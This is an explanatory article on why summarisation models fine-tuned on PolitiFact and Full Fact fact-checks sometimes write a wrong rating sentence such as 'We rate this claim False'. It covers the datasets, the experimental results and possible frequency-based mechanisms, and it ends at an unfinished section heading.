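# Hallucinated verdicts in language models trained to summarise fact-checks

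## What are these models asked to write, and how can a verdict go wrong?

Organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain check whether public statements are true and publish their findings in long articles. Since about 2020, researchers have trained language models, programs that produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time, to condense such an article into a short passage giving the conclusion and the main reasons for it. A verdict is hallucinated when the model writes a sentence such as "We rate this claim False" although the article shows the claim to be true. Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023) reported in *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations* that their models occasionally did this, and attributed it to how common the sentence is in the training data.

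### The parts of a fact-check

Russo and colleagues use records with three parts. The claim is a short statement whose truth is in question. The article is the journalist's full discussion of the claim, including the facts that support the conclusion. The verdict text is a much shorter passage, usually a paragraph, that explains why the claim is or is not accurate.

*Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a PolitiFact record that contains a claim, an article, a verdict text and a label. The claim is that the last major oil spill from a drilling accident in America happened in 1969. In the article, the journalist reviews the history of well blowouts, notes that two American spills in 1970 rank among the ten largest in the world, and reports interviews with three scientists who said that a spill's volume has little to do with its impact.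 The verdict text summarises this in a few sentences: the country's largest blowout did happen in 1969, but calling it the last major spill is wrong. The label is Half True.

That label is the rating, which is separate from the text that explains it. PolitiFact uses six ratings, which *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) defines in descending order of truthfulness. True means accurate with nothing significant missing. Mostly True means accurate but in need of clarification, Half True means partially accurate but missing important details or taking things out of context, and Mostly False means containing an element of truth but ignoring critical facts. False means not accurate, and Pants on Fire means not accurate and ridiculous. The writer of the article recommends a rating, and a panel of at least three editors decides. Other publishers have their own scales. For *Explainable Automated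 Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, Kotonya and Toni (2020) gathered claims from several fact-checking and news-review sites, found 141 different labels and reduced them to four.

PolitiFact's verdict texts usually end by stating the rating. One of them, on Donald Trump's financial disclosures, ends with "Trump's statement is inaccurate. We rate it False." The second sentence is a verdict sentence. It repeats a decision the editors have already made and adds nothing to the explanation, but it may be the only sentence that matters to a reader in a hurry.

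Researchers use the word "verdict" inconsistently. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) uses it for the label and calls the explanation a "justification". Russo and colleagues call the whole explanatory paragraph the verdict, and warn in a footnote that others mean the label. A hallucinated verdict is an error in the verdict sentence, the one sentence that is supposed to report the rating. That sentence can be wrong even when the rating in the record and nearly all of the generated text are right.

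### Why researchers treat the task as summarisation

A label alone persuades few people, and Guo and colleagues point out that journalists have to convince readers of their interpretation of the evidence. Most early work on automated fact-checking nevertheless focused on predicting labels. Atanasova and colleagues presented the first study of generating the explanations. They treated the task as summarisation, where a model is given the long article and has to produce something close to the short text that a journalist wrote.

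The framing is practical because the training examples already exist. PolitiFact had been publishing long articles with short summaries for years. After filtering, Atanasova and colleagues had 10,146 pairs to train on. The articles averaged 904 words and the human-written verdict texts averaged 89.

An obvious weakness of summarising fact-checks is that it assumes a fact-check article already exists. *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2024) describes the general pipeline as gathering evidence, predicting a rating and then explaining it. A summariser skips the hard part, gathering evidence and reaching a rating, because somebody has already done it. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Truong and Tian, 2026) calls the assumption unrealistic because the article exists only once a person has verified the claim. Some of the field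 has since moved on to writing explanations, or whole fact-checking articles, directly from source documents. Summarising finished fact-checks is still useful, because Russo and colleagues observe that social media users rarely click through to a debunking article and tend not to finish a long one. A good short version could reach people whom the original does not.

The unrealistic assumption makes errors easier to study, because the model does not have to find evidence or decide which of two sources to trust. If it rates a true claim False, missing research can't explain the error, provided the relevant passages reached the model. Some of those passages may not reach it. The model that Atanasova and colleagues used accepts at most 512 words at once, well short of the average article, so they fed it overlapping stretches of text and merged the results. Russo and colleagues shortened their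 articles before giving them to the model. A fair test of a verdict sentence therefore compares it with the text the model received, which can be less than the journalist published.

Writing the verdict sentence also takes judgement, which is a different skill from picking out the main points for a summary. When Atanasova and colleagues prepared their data, they separated the closing summary from the rest of each article and, like earlier researchers, deleted sentences with words that give the label away. The remaining article is mostly evidence and argument, so a model that has to produce a rating from it must judge the claim, much as the editors did. This was hard for the small models of the time. A classifier that the same researchers trained to choose among the six ratings from the article alone reached an F1 score of 0.313, where 1 would be perfect. Training on the journalists' own verdict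 texts instead, again without the label words, raised the score only to 0.443. The researchers suggest that the dataset may have been too small, or the task difficult even for people. Some of the errors were presumably between neighbouring ratings like Half True and Mostly True, which are much less serious than calling a true claim false.

### Copying and rewriting

Summarisers come in two broad types. Extractive summarisers copy sentences from the source. The model of Atanasova and colleagues takes the claim and the article, scores every sentence by how likely it is to belong in the explanation, and outputs the top four, which is the average length of a human-written verdict text. They trained it to pick the four sentences in each article that shared the most two-word sequences with the journalist's summary. An extractive system can choose badly, and sentences taken out of context can mislead,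 but it can only output "We rate this claim False" if that sentence appears in the article.

An abstractive summariser writes new sentences. Kotonya and Toni preferred this approach for health claims because a model that chooses its own words can explain technical matters in simpler ones. They took a summariser already trained on news stories and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further, on articles paired with explanations. Russo and colleagues combined the two types, using an extractive step to shorten the article and then a fine-tuned abstractive model to write the verdict text from what was left.

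A model that rephrases a fact-check can introduce errors. One claim in Kotonya and Toni's data was that Obamacare required patients aged 76 and older to go through their primary care physician before Medicare would cover a hospital stay. The human explanation was that Obamacare had no such requirement. One of the fine-tuned models instead produced a sentence about Medicare not having to admit patients once they had paid a deductible, which sounds like an answer but doesn't address the claim. Guo and colleagues listed this kind of unfaithfulness as a significant unsolved problem for machine-written explanations.

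### How a fine-tuned model writes

A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, it uses the source and the text so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate procedure, called decoding, then picks one token and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until decoding picks a special token that marks the end.

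In symbols, let $X$ be the source and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of the output. The probability of the whole output is then the product of the probabilities at each step, which *Fast and Slow Generating* (2024) writes as

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} p(y_i \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

The verdict a model writes after "We rate this claim" depends on both the article and the explanation it has just written.

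The simplest decoding method, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely token. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps those whose tokens have the highest combined probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as suited to translation and summarisation. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after discarding the least likely ones. Russo and colleagues tried beam search and three forms of sampling. Chat systems now mostly use sampling, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes beam search as largely abandoned in such systems.

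Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "We rate this claim" a model gives "False" a probability of 0.6 and "True" 0.3. Greedy decoding will always write "False", while sampling will write "True" in about three runs in ten. Neither method checks the verdict against the article. The article affects the choice only through the probabilities, so ordinary decoding cannot detect when they favour the wrong word.

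The training that sets these probabilities does not single out the rating either. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to make the human-written text more probable, token by token. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) write in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that this "does not necessarily reward models for being faithful". The word "False" in a verdict sentence decides what a reader will believe, but the standard training objective gives it no more weight than any of the hundred or so other tokens. As a result, a very frequent sentence can have more influence than it should.

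### Contradicting the source and adding to it

Researchers call output hallucinated when it is not faithful to the source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) divides hallucinations into two kinds. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source. The survey's example is a summary that gives 2021 as the year US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine, when the news story gives 2019. Extrinsic hallucinations add something that the source neither supports nor rules out, and that may be true. The survey's example of these is a summary stating that China has started clinical trials of a Covid-19 vaccine, when the story reports that trials have begun but does not mention China.

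A hallucinated verdict is intrinsic under this definition because the article supports one conclusion and the verdict sentence states the opposite. The classification is less clear under the older definition of Maynez and colleagues, which sorts hallucinations by where their material comes from. An intrinsic error misuses information in the document, while an extrinsic error ignores the document. By that test, a stock sentence the model learned from its training data looks extrinsic. The definition of Ji and colleagues is more practical here because anyone with the article and the output can apply it without knowing how the model produced the output.

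In both cases, the summary is compared with the article rather than with the facts. Ji and colleagues call agreement with the source "faithfulness" and agreement with the facts "factuality". If PolitiFact's editors made a mistake, a summary that repeated it would still be faithful, and one that contradicted the article would be a hallucination even if it was right.

In an invented example, a mayor claims that the city planted 12,000 trees last year. The fact-checker's article cites planting records that show 12,040 trees and a university survey that found nearly the same number, and concludes that the mayor is right. The model then writes a summary with the wrong verdict: "The mayor said the city planted 12,000 trees last year. City records put the figure at 12,040, and an independent survey supports them. We rate this claim False."

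The first two sentences are a good summary. The third contradicts both the article and the first two sentences, so a careful reader could tell that something was wrong without opening the article. Kotonya and Toni call an explanation locally coherent if no two of its sentences contradict each other, and this text is not. Eldifrawi and colleagues describe a related problem in systems that predict the rating and write the explanation independently. The two can disagree because neither process has access to the other's result. The tree example is stranger because a single model wrote all three sentences and had the first two in its context when it produced the last.

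A low rating after a favourable explanation is not always a contradiction. PolitiFact once checked a claim that Muslim nations did not "call out" people who celebrated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The fact-checkers found no official condemnation of the celebrations, so what the claim said was accurate, but they rated it Half True because it left out that Muslim governments had condemned the attacks themselves. A model that reported the same finding and gave the same rating would be correct. In the tree example, the verdict does contradict the explanation, because False on PolitiFact's scale means that a statement is not accurate, and the model had just reported records showing that the statement was accurate.

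## What did the study that reported the fault do and find?

Russo and colleagues compared hundreds of combinations of methods for summarising fact-checks, using two collections of fact-checks, to find which came closest to what a journalist would write. They were not studying wrong verdicts, and they mention hallucinated verdicts in only one sentence, in a limitations section near the end of the paper. Most of what can be learned about the fault therefore comes from the design of the study, above all one decision about the training data.

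### Two collections of fact-checks

The larger collection, LIAR++, has 6,451 records that PolitiFact published between 2007 and 2016, mostly about statements by politicians. The researchers built it from LIAR-PLUS, a dataset of 12,836 statements that Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan released in 2018 and that Atanasova and colleagues used for their extractive summariser.

Many PolitiFact articles end with a section headed "Our ruling" or "Summing up", and LIAR-PLUS used that section as the verdict text. For articles without one, it used the last five sentences. Russo and colleagues compared the two kinds of verdict text, found the five-sentence extracts worse, and removed those records.

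Alhindi and colleagues had built LIAR-PLUS to train classifiers that predict the rating, so they removed every sentence containing a word that gave the rating away. Russo and colleagues call these "forbidden sentences" and restored them in LIAR++, because their models were supposed to write whole verdict texts. The choice was reasonable, since PolitiFact's verdict texts end with a rating and a summary without a conclusion would imitate them poorly. But it also meant that the models saw verdict sentences throughout their training and learned to write them.

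LIAR++ is easily confused with LIAR-PLUS-PLUS, a different dataset from the same year. *Beware of deception* (2023) introduced LIAR-PLUS-PLUS, which adds a justification shortened to one or two sentences to each LIAR-PLUS record.

LIAR++ verdict texts follow a template. The first sentence repeats the claim, usually word for word. The middle gives the reasons, and the text usually ends with a line like "We rate the claim [label]". To check the opening, Russo and colleagues measured how many of a claim's words also appeared in its verdict text. The average was 71%. It fell to 39% when they deleted the first sentence, but was almost unchanged when they deleted the last.

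They did no such test on the ending. They describe it as the usual one but don't report how many verdict texts have it, how often each rating appears in it, or how often the exact sentence "we rate this statement as false" occurs. The three PolitiFact endings they print are worded differently: "we rate it Mostly True", "We rate it False" and "That meets our definition of Half True". The sentence they later call very common may be several similar sentences, and an explanation based on frequency would then need to specify which of them are being counted.

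The second collection, FullFact, is a new dataset of 1,838 records from the British site, published between 2010 and 2021. It covers health, the economy, crime, law and education, among other topics. Full Fact displays its verdict text as a separate element on the web page, so the researchers didn't have to reconstruct it. The verdicts average about 30 tokens (here roughly words) in two sentences, compared with 114 tokens in six sentences for LIAR++. One of them responds to a claim that Covid-19 vaccines may cause an acquired immune deficiency. It begins with the single word "False" and then explains in one sentence that the claim misuses data on infection rates. Full Fact's writers sometimes state a judgement like this, but they don't use PolitiFact's closing formula.

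### The experiments

Nearly all the LIAR++ articles were too long for at least some of the models, so every experiment began by shortening the article. The researchers tried three methods. Truncation keeps the beginning or the end of the article. LexRank, an older algorithm, scores each sentence by how central it is to the article. SBERT, a small language model, turns sentences into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, which the researchers used to rank an article's sentences by similarity to the claim. With LexRank and SBERT, they took sentences from either the top or the bottom of the ranking and put them in either ranked order or their original order. With the two kinds of truncation, this gave ten ways to shorten an article.

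The shortened article could serve as the verdict itself or go to an abstractive model for rewriting. The researchers used four abstractive models that others had already trained to summarise news: T5, two versions of Pegasus, and DistilBART. These are small by current standards, with 305 to 738 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. T5 and one Pegasus model accept up to 512 tokens of input, and the other two accept up to 1,024. In preliminary tests, two models designed for longer inputs did worse, even on long articles.

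The study tested each model without further training, after fine-tuning on shortened articles, and after fine-tuning on shortened articles with the claim attached. It used four decoding methods. Beam search kept five partial texts at a time. Top-k sampling chose from the 40 most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling chose from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.9. Typical sampling favoured tokens whose surprisal (negative log probability) was close to the expected surprisal of the next token. Ten ways of shortening, four models, three training settings, four decoding methods and two datasets make 960 configurations.

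Russo and colleagues scored the results with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a generated text shares with the journalist's version. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. Each score combines the share of the generated text that matches the journalist's version with the share of the journalist's version that the generated text covers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores below are for ROUGE-1. The Pegasus scores are for the version with the longer input, which worked from sentences that SBERT selected and used beam search.

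| Method | LIAR++ | FullFact |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the article | 0.347 | 0.258 |
| Sentences selected by LexRank | 0.373 | 0.267 |
| Sentences selected by SBERT | 0.393 | 0.300 |
| Pegasus without fine-tuning | 0.267 | 0.281 |
| Pegasus fine-tuned on articles | 0.463 | 0.319 |
| Pegasus fine-tuned on claims and articles | 0.476 | 0.355 |

Copying sentences similar to the claim worked better than using an abstractive model that had not been trained on fact-checks. After fine-tuning, abstractive models did better than pure extraction, with a best score on LIAR++ of 0.476 compared with 0.393. Attaching the claim to the input helped all four models on both datasets. Beam search was the best of the four decoding methods. The researchers concluded that, where training data exists, it is best to select sentences by their similarity to the claim and then have a fine-tuned model rewrite them.

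Fine-tuning helped much more on LIAR++ than on FullFact. Training on articles alone raised the Pegasus score by 0.196 on LIAR++ but by only 0.038 on FullFact, and the other three models showed the same pattern. LIAR++ has more than three times as many records, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Another likely reason is that its verdicts follow a template. A model that learns to restate the claim at the start and give a rating at the end will match several words of almost any PolitiFact verdict, whether or not it summarises the article correctly. The researchers recognised part of this problem, noting that a program that only wrote "It is not true that" followed by the claim would score well on ROUGE without explaining anything.

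A sample output that Russo and colleagues present as good quality shows that a model can misjudge a claim without using a stock sentence. The claim was that Covid-19 vaccinations in the UK had caused 1,400 deaths and injured a million people. Full Fact explained in its verdict that these were deaths and possible side effects reported after vaccination, not necessarily caused by it. A Pegasus model fine-tuned on FullFact wrote that the claim was "technically correct", and added that a report of a death after vaccination does not prove that the vaccine caused it. The explanation is sound, but "technically correct" is too favourable a verdict on a claim that the vaccine had killed people.

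### The sentence about wrong verdicts

In their limitations section, the researchers write that language models hallucinate, and that having a source document reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They call some hallucinations "critical" and give one example: "We occasionally obtain the sentence 'we rate this statement as false'" when the statement is true. They attribute this error to the LIAR++ training data, where this is "a very common sentence". They also list other limitations, such as the restriction to English.

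The paper's report is fairly good evidence that the fault exists, because the researchers had access to the outputs and no reason to invent a defect in their own models. It is much weaker evidence of how often the fault occurs. "Occasionally" could mean one output in a thousand or one in twenty, and the paper gives neither the number of wrong verdicts nor the number of outputs that anyone read. ROUGE could not have supplied the rate, since one wrong word in a hundred barely changes the score. Presumably somebody noticed the errors while reading samples.

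The paper does not include an example either. One would have shown whether the rest of the verdict text supported the claim, as in the invented case of the mayor's trees, or whether the whole text supported the wrong conclusion. The model would have summarised the article correctly and gone wrong only at the end in the first case, but misread the article in the second. An example would also have shown whether "true" in the researchers' description means PolitiFact's top rating or includes claims rated Mostly True, for which a verdict of False is still wrong but a smaller error.

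It is also unclear which configurations were affected. Models without fine-tuning had never learned PolitiFact's formula, so the likely candidates are the ones fine-tuned on LIAR++, which account for 320 of the 960 configurations. Within that group, what an error means depends heavily on the decoding method. Under top-k sampling, a model that gives "True" a probability of 0.9 will still write something else in about one run in ten, so some wrong verdicts would be due to chance. Beam search does not sample, so an error there would mean that the model gave the text with the wrong verdict a higher probability than the alternatives it kept. Configurations also differed in how much evidence remained after the article was shortened.

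The explanation is plausible, and the researchers knew their data well, but they did not test it by varying how common the sentence is and checking whether the errors changed. They also do not mention the opposite error, in which a model writes "True" about a false claim. If frequency is the cause, that error should be rarer wherever "True" is the less common ending, so even a rough count of both errors would have been informative.

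### A PolitiFact ending on a Full Fact claim

The most useful evidence about the verdict sentence comes from an experiment testing how well the models handled unfamiliar material. Russo and colleagues fine-tuned them on one dataset and tested them on the other, and scores fell sharply. Pegasus trained on LIAR++ claims and articles scored 0.286 on FullFact, hardly better than with no fine-tuning. The researchers attributed the drop to the difference in style rather than any decline in quality, and printed an output from each direction to illustrate this.

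In one example, a model trained on LIAR++ received a Full Fact article about the claim that university applications had fallen by 4%. Full Fact's own verdict is a single sentence confirming that the number of applicants was down 4% on the previous year. The model reported the same fall, attributed it to lower numbers from England, Wales and the EU, mentioned that the population had fewer 18-year-olds, and ended with "We rate this claim True."

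Full Fact does not end its verdict texts this way, so the model almost certainly learned the sentence from PolitiFact. The other output supports this reading. A model trained on FullFact was given PolitiFact's article on Muslim nations and the attacks of 11 September 2001. It reported much the same findings as the fact-checkers but left out their rating, Half True, because its training had not taught it to end with one.

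So whether a model writes a verdict sentence depends heavily on its training data, and the commonness of the formula explains this well. Which rating it gives is a separate matter. In the university example, the model correctly wrote "True", although the researchers believed that the training data favoured "false", so it doesn't always reproduce one stock ending. The article, or the explanation the model had just written, probably influenced the rating. But this is one output that the researchers picked to illustrate style, and the model may have been right by chance.

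A further experiment suggests that the habit depends on the input. The researchers trained one Pegasus model on both datasets and tested it on each. It scored 0.473 on LIAR++ and 0.367 on FullFact, about the same as models trained on each dataset separately. They concluded that a single model can keep the two styles apart. To do that, it has to infer from the claim and the shortened article which publisher it is imitating, and therefore whether to end with a rating. Apparently it could, and this is easier than working out from the same input whether a claim is true.

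### What became of the limitation

Russo's doctoral thesis at the University of Trento, *Through Smoke and Mirrors of the Post-Truth Era* (2026), reprints these experiments as a chapter. The chapter includes the datasets, the scores and the university example, but not the sentence about false ratings for true statements. Its conclusions describe the generated verdict texts as "factually grounded". In an earlier background chapter, Russo promises to compare how decoding methods affect faithfulness, but the experiments chapter reports only ROUGE scores, so it adds no count of wrong verdicts.

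In the thesis's final chapter, Russo warns that verdict texts "can drift from the supporting evidence", particularly when a system has searched for its own evidence and found documents that are incomplete or only partly relevant. This is a more general problem than the one reported in 2023, when the models worked from articles that journalists had written about the claim being checked. Russo does not withdraw or develop the earlier observation.

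The later research had also moved to data in which the fault would be hard to see. The thesis's experiments no longer use LIAR++ after the chapter on it. Two chapters use Full Fact's claims and versions of them rewritten in the style of social media posts. Another introduces EuroVerdict, a set of 1,642 claims in eight European languages, with verdict texts by professional fact-checkers. The fact-checkers selected only claims that had been rated false, partly false or missing context. Several of the printed verdict texts, both human and generated, open with "The claim is false", a stock sentence much like PolitiFact's, but a model cannot wrongly reject a true claim if it never receives one. When Russo had a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, reason step by step and label the claims as true or false, it labelled 237 of 245 as false. The thesis counts this as more than 95% correct,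 though a model that ignored the articles and called every claim false would have scored 100%.

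## How could a common sentence override the article?

Russo and colleagues blamed hallucinated verdicts on a common sentence, but did not describe how it could override an article that contradicts it. The way fine-tuned models work suggests a plausible mechanism, which is consistent with their report but which they did not test.

### The frame and the rating word

Most LIAR++ verdict texts end with a fixed phrase, or frame, such as "We rate this claim", followed by a rating. The frame follows articles of every kind, so its probability given the article and the text so far (its conditional probability) is close to its probability whatever the article (its marginal probability). A model that learns to write the frame after every explanation will nearly always match the journalist.

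Once the model has written the frame, very few words can finish the sentence. PolitiFact has six ratings, and none of them means "the evidence is unclear", so the next token determines the verdict. If the model has found little in the article that separates true claims from false ones, its best prediction is the word that most often followed the frame in training. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister, 2022) hypothesises more generally that summarisers fall back on text with a high marginal probability when they are uncertain.

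Sometimes the decision comes a little earlier, because PolitiFact's writers often quote the official definition of a rating before giving it. A LIAR++ verdict text about Hillary Clinton's claim that hate crimes against American Muslims had tripled repeats the definition of Mostly True, "accurate but needs clarification or additional information", and then concludes "so we rate it Mostly True". Once a model imitating this ending writes "accurate but", the rating follows almost automatically. In the text on Donald Trump's finances, the deciding word is "inaccurate", one sentence before "We rate it False".

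### How little the rating counts in training

A LIAR++ verdict text averages about 150 tokens, counting the word fragments that the models use. A one-word rating is typically one of them, or 0.7% of the text. Fine-tuning minimises the loss, which is the average negative log probability of the tokens in the journalist's version:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(y_i \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

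Suppose further training raises the probability of the correct rating word from 0.3 to 0.9. This is a large improvement for a reader, because the model now usually gives the correct rating. But the average loss per token on a 150-token text falls by only $\ln 3 / 150$, or about 0.007. The model could get the same reduction by making every token in the text 0.7% more likely, for example by raising each probability from 0.500 to 0.504.

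Russo and colleagues trained each model for five passes through the data and then used the version with the lowest loss on evaluation texts. This standard practice favours models that write convincing PolitiFact prose, but it barely tests whether they get the rating right. A version that judged claims better could easily be rejected in favour of one that was very slightly better at predicting the rest of the text.

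A model can learn to rate claims even if the rating word makes up only a small share of the loss. Nearly every training text supplies an example, and each one raises the probability of the correct rating. The words of the frame also soon become so predictable that they add almost nothing to the loss, while the rating stays uncertain and keeps contributing. The rating's small share of the loss therefore better explains why the fault could persist through training unnoticed than why it arose. For the fault to arise, the model must also have had difficulty inferring the right rating from its input.

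### Evidence lost before the model writes

The problem arises partly because the models often do not receive the whole article. In LIAR++, 98% of articles exceed the 512-token limit of two of the four models, and 54% exceed the 1,024-token limit of the other two. The average article is 1,132 tokens long, so the models with the lower limit receive less than half of it.

The selection method determines which half the model reads. SBERT, which gave the best results, kept the sentences most similar to the claim, which may not be the ones that settle it. Russo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the most similar sentences might just rephrase the claim, and PolitiFact's articles do quote claims at length. The researchers also tried keeping the least similar sentences, which did much worse as summaries, with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.245 compared with 0.393. But the journalists' verdict texts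 restate the claim too, so selecting sentences that repeat it raises the ROUGE score, making the score a poor measure of which sentences contain the better evidence.

SBERT's two-sentence summary of the Full Fact article on 1,400 supposed vaccine deaths, for example, reports that a free newspaper had made the claim and gives the medicines regulator's figure of just over 1,470 deaths following vaccination. On that evidence, the claim looks true. The summary omits the decisive point that the vaccine did not necessarily cause those deaths. The fine-tuned models received longer selections than this, and the one whose output Russo and colleagues print did mention the point. Still, a selection can omit the decisive sentence, which may be the one confirming a true claim.

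When Atanasova and colleagues trained their rating classifier on only the four sentences in each article that best matched the journalist's summary, its F1 score was 0.300, slightly below the 0.313 it reached with the full article. They concluded that the selected sentences leave out information that matters for the rating. But both scores were low, so judging the claim seems to have been a bigger problem than missing text.

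Much larger models also do poorly. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tested three general-purpose models on LIAR++ articles. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, more than nine times as many as any model in the 2023 study, and chose the correct rating out of five 31% to 36% of the time. They were not fine-tuned for the task, and in a separate test small changes to the instructions moved scores by up to ten points, so higher scores are possible. On another set of PolitiFact articles, the same models were right 45% to 60% of the time when the articles still contained the fact-checkers' rulings and comments, and 28% to 34% of the time after annotators removed that material. The LIAR++ results are close to the lower range, probably because the closing ruling is in the verdict text and not in the article.

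The annotators also removed more text from articles about false claims (25%) than from articles about true ones (10%). PolitiFact's writers apparently devote more of an article to judgement when a claim is false. If the same is true of the body of LIAR++ articles, signs that a claim is true would be weaker than signs that it is false, and a model would be uncertain about true claims more often. This is speculative, since some of the text the annotators cut was the closing ruling.

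An article can even seem to support the wrong verdict. *Where is your Evidence* (Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan, 2018) discusses the claim that Canada had created more jobs than the United States in January. PolitiFact rated it True, but its verdict text first gives figures for November and December, when the United States had created several times as many jobs as Canada, and only then says that January was different. All four versions of the classifier examined in the paper got this claim wrong, which Alhindi and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of handling dates. A summariser that misses the significance of "January" would find mostly evidence against a true claim.

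### Weighing the article against frequency

Bayes' rule shows how uncertain evidence combines with the frequency of each rating. Assume for simplicity that there are only two ratings, and let $E$ be whatever evidence the model has managed to extract from its input. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{False} \mid E)}{P(\text{True} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{False})}{P(\text{True})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{False})}{P(E \mid \text{True})}$$

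The first ratio on the right is how often the training texts end in False compared with True. The second is how much more often evidence of this kind accompanies false claims than true ones. Training pushes a language model towards probabilities that obey this rule because they give the lowest average loss, although the model does not explicitly carry out the calculation.

In an invented example, the training summaries end in False three times as often as True. The claim is true, and the evidence left after the article was shortened favours True by 2 to 1. The odds of False are then $3 \times \tfrac{1}{2}$, or 3 to 2, so the model gives False a probability of 60%. If the evidence favoured True by 10 to 1, the odds of False would be 3 to 10, and the model would give True a probability of 77%. The more common verdict overrides the article only when the evidence against it is weak, which here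 means less than 3 to 1. The same claim could therefore get either verdict, depending on whether the article's strongest sentence reached the model.

A model trained to predict can make fewer errors by favouring the most common verdict over its reading of the article. Suppose that there are 300 false claims and 100 true ones, and that the model's reading of an article points to the right rating two times in three. The reading will point to True for 100 of the false claims and about 67 of the true ones. Even when the reading points to True, the claim is more likely to be false, so the best guess is always False. Guessing False every time minimises the total number of errors at 100, but all of them are true claims called false. Following the reading would make about 133 errors, 100 on false claims and about 33 on true ones.

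That example assumes the decoding method picks the most likely rating. If the model sampled ratings in proportion to these probabilities, it would call about 69 true claims false and about 69 false claims true. Errors in only one direction would therefore suggest beam search or greedy decoding.

A weak model could realistically read an article correctly two times in three. Alhindi and colleagues gave their classifiers the claim and the journalist's verdict text, without the words that reveal the rating, and asked them to separate the three higher ratings from the three lower ones. The F1 scores on the test set were between 0.66 and 0.68. These were simple classifiers from 2018, and a fine-tuned Pegasus model may well have been better. The assumption that False outnumbers True by 3 to 1 is harder to defend.

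### How common is the rating False?

The claims in LIAR++ come originally from LIAR, a PolitiFact collection that Wang (2017) described in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* as "relatively well-balanced". LIAR has 1,050 claims rated Pants on Fire and between 2,063 and 2,638 for each of the other five ratings. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) reports that the training portion has 1,995 claims rated False and 1,676 rated True, a ratio of only 1.2 to 1. The most common rating is Half True, with 2,114 claims. The parts of LIAR-PLUS that Alhindi and colleagues set aside for validation and testing are similar, with 513 claims rated False, 380 rated True and 515 rated Half True.

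The mechanism has little effect when ratings are this even. If the odds are 1.2 to 1 against True, evidence favouring True by 2 to 1 is enough for the model to give True a probability of 62.5%. A model with no information about the claim that defaulted to the most common rating would write "Half True".

Newer PolitiFact collections are less balanced than LIAR. The table shows the share of claims with each rating in LIAR and two newer collections, counting Pants on Fire as False. Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues gathered one of these from PolitiFact's website for *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025), and Shukla and colleagues describe the other.

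| Rating | LIAR, training portion | Sahitaj and colleagues | Shukla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 28% | 29% | 39% |
| Mostly False | 16% | 18% | 16% |
| Half True | 21% | 20% | 17% |
| Mostly True | 19% | 19% | 16% |
| True | 16% | 14% | 12% |

False outnumbers True by 1.7 to 1 in the first column, 2.1 to 1 in the second and 3.4 to 1 in the third. Social media posts are probably the main reason for the gap between the last two. Sahitaj and colleagues left out claims not attributed to public figures, such as these posts, because PolitiFact had rated most of them false. The collection Shukla and colleagues describe includes them. A summariser's training data could thus have odds like those in the invented example if it came from recent fact-checks, but the articles in LIAR++ date from 2007 to 2016.

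Russo and colleagues give no breakdown of the ratings in LIAR++. The dataset keeps only about half of the LIAR-PLUS records, so its ratings may be more lopsided than those in LIAR, but they would have to be much more lopsided for False to reach 3 to 1.

### A common rating or a common sentence?

Russo and colleagues described a sentence as very common, rather than a rating. If journalists nearly always announce False in the same words but announce True in several different ways, the sentence announcing False can be the most common ending even when the ratings are evenly balanced.

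Suppose a model cannot tell 300 articles apart, and 200 of them conclude that the claim is true while 100 conclude that it is false. Of the 100 that conclude it is false, 75 end with "We rate this statement as false" and the rest use various other wordings. The 200 that conclude it is true are split evenly among four endings, including "We rate this statement as true", so each appears 50 times. The most common ending is therefore "We rate this statement as false", even though two thirds of the articles conclude that the claim is true.

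A model that had learned these proportions perfectly could still write the wrong verdict. Beam search looks for the most probable text, which here is the False sentence. Greedy decoding reaches the same sentence by first picking the most common frame, "We rate this statement as", which begins 125 of the 300 endings. After those words, "false" appears 75 times and "true" 50 times, so the model gives "false" a probability of 60%. Choosing that frame therefore leads the model to call the claim false when it is probably true. Sampling would not have this bias, and would produce a verdict of "true" about two times in three.

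This version of the explanation fits the report better than one based on the frequency of ratings, because it doesn't require False to be unusually common. It also fits the finding that beam search gave the best ROUGE scores, since a method that prefers stock phrases will match those in the journalists' texts. But it depends on journalists using more uniform wording for False than for True, and the few published examples don't suggest that they do. Wang's False example ends with "We rule this statement False" and Russo and colleagues' ends with "We rate it False", neither of which is the sentence the models produced. Wang's two Pants on Fire examples also differ, with "We rate his claim" in one and "We rate the claim" in the other.

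A handful of examples can't settle the matter, and nobody appears to have published a count of exact endings. LIAR-PLUS can't be used to make one because Alhindi and colleagues removed the rating sentences. LIAR++ includes them, and Russo and colleagues have published the code that builds it, so anyone could list the endings by rating and count how often "we rate this statement as false" occurs.

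## Is there evidence that frequency causes such errors?

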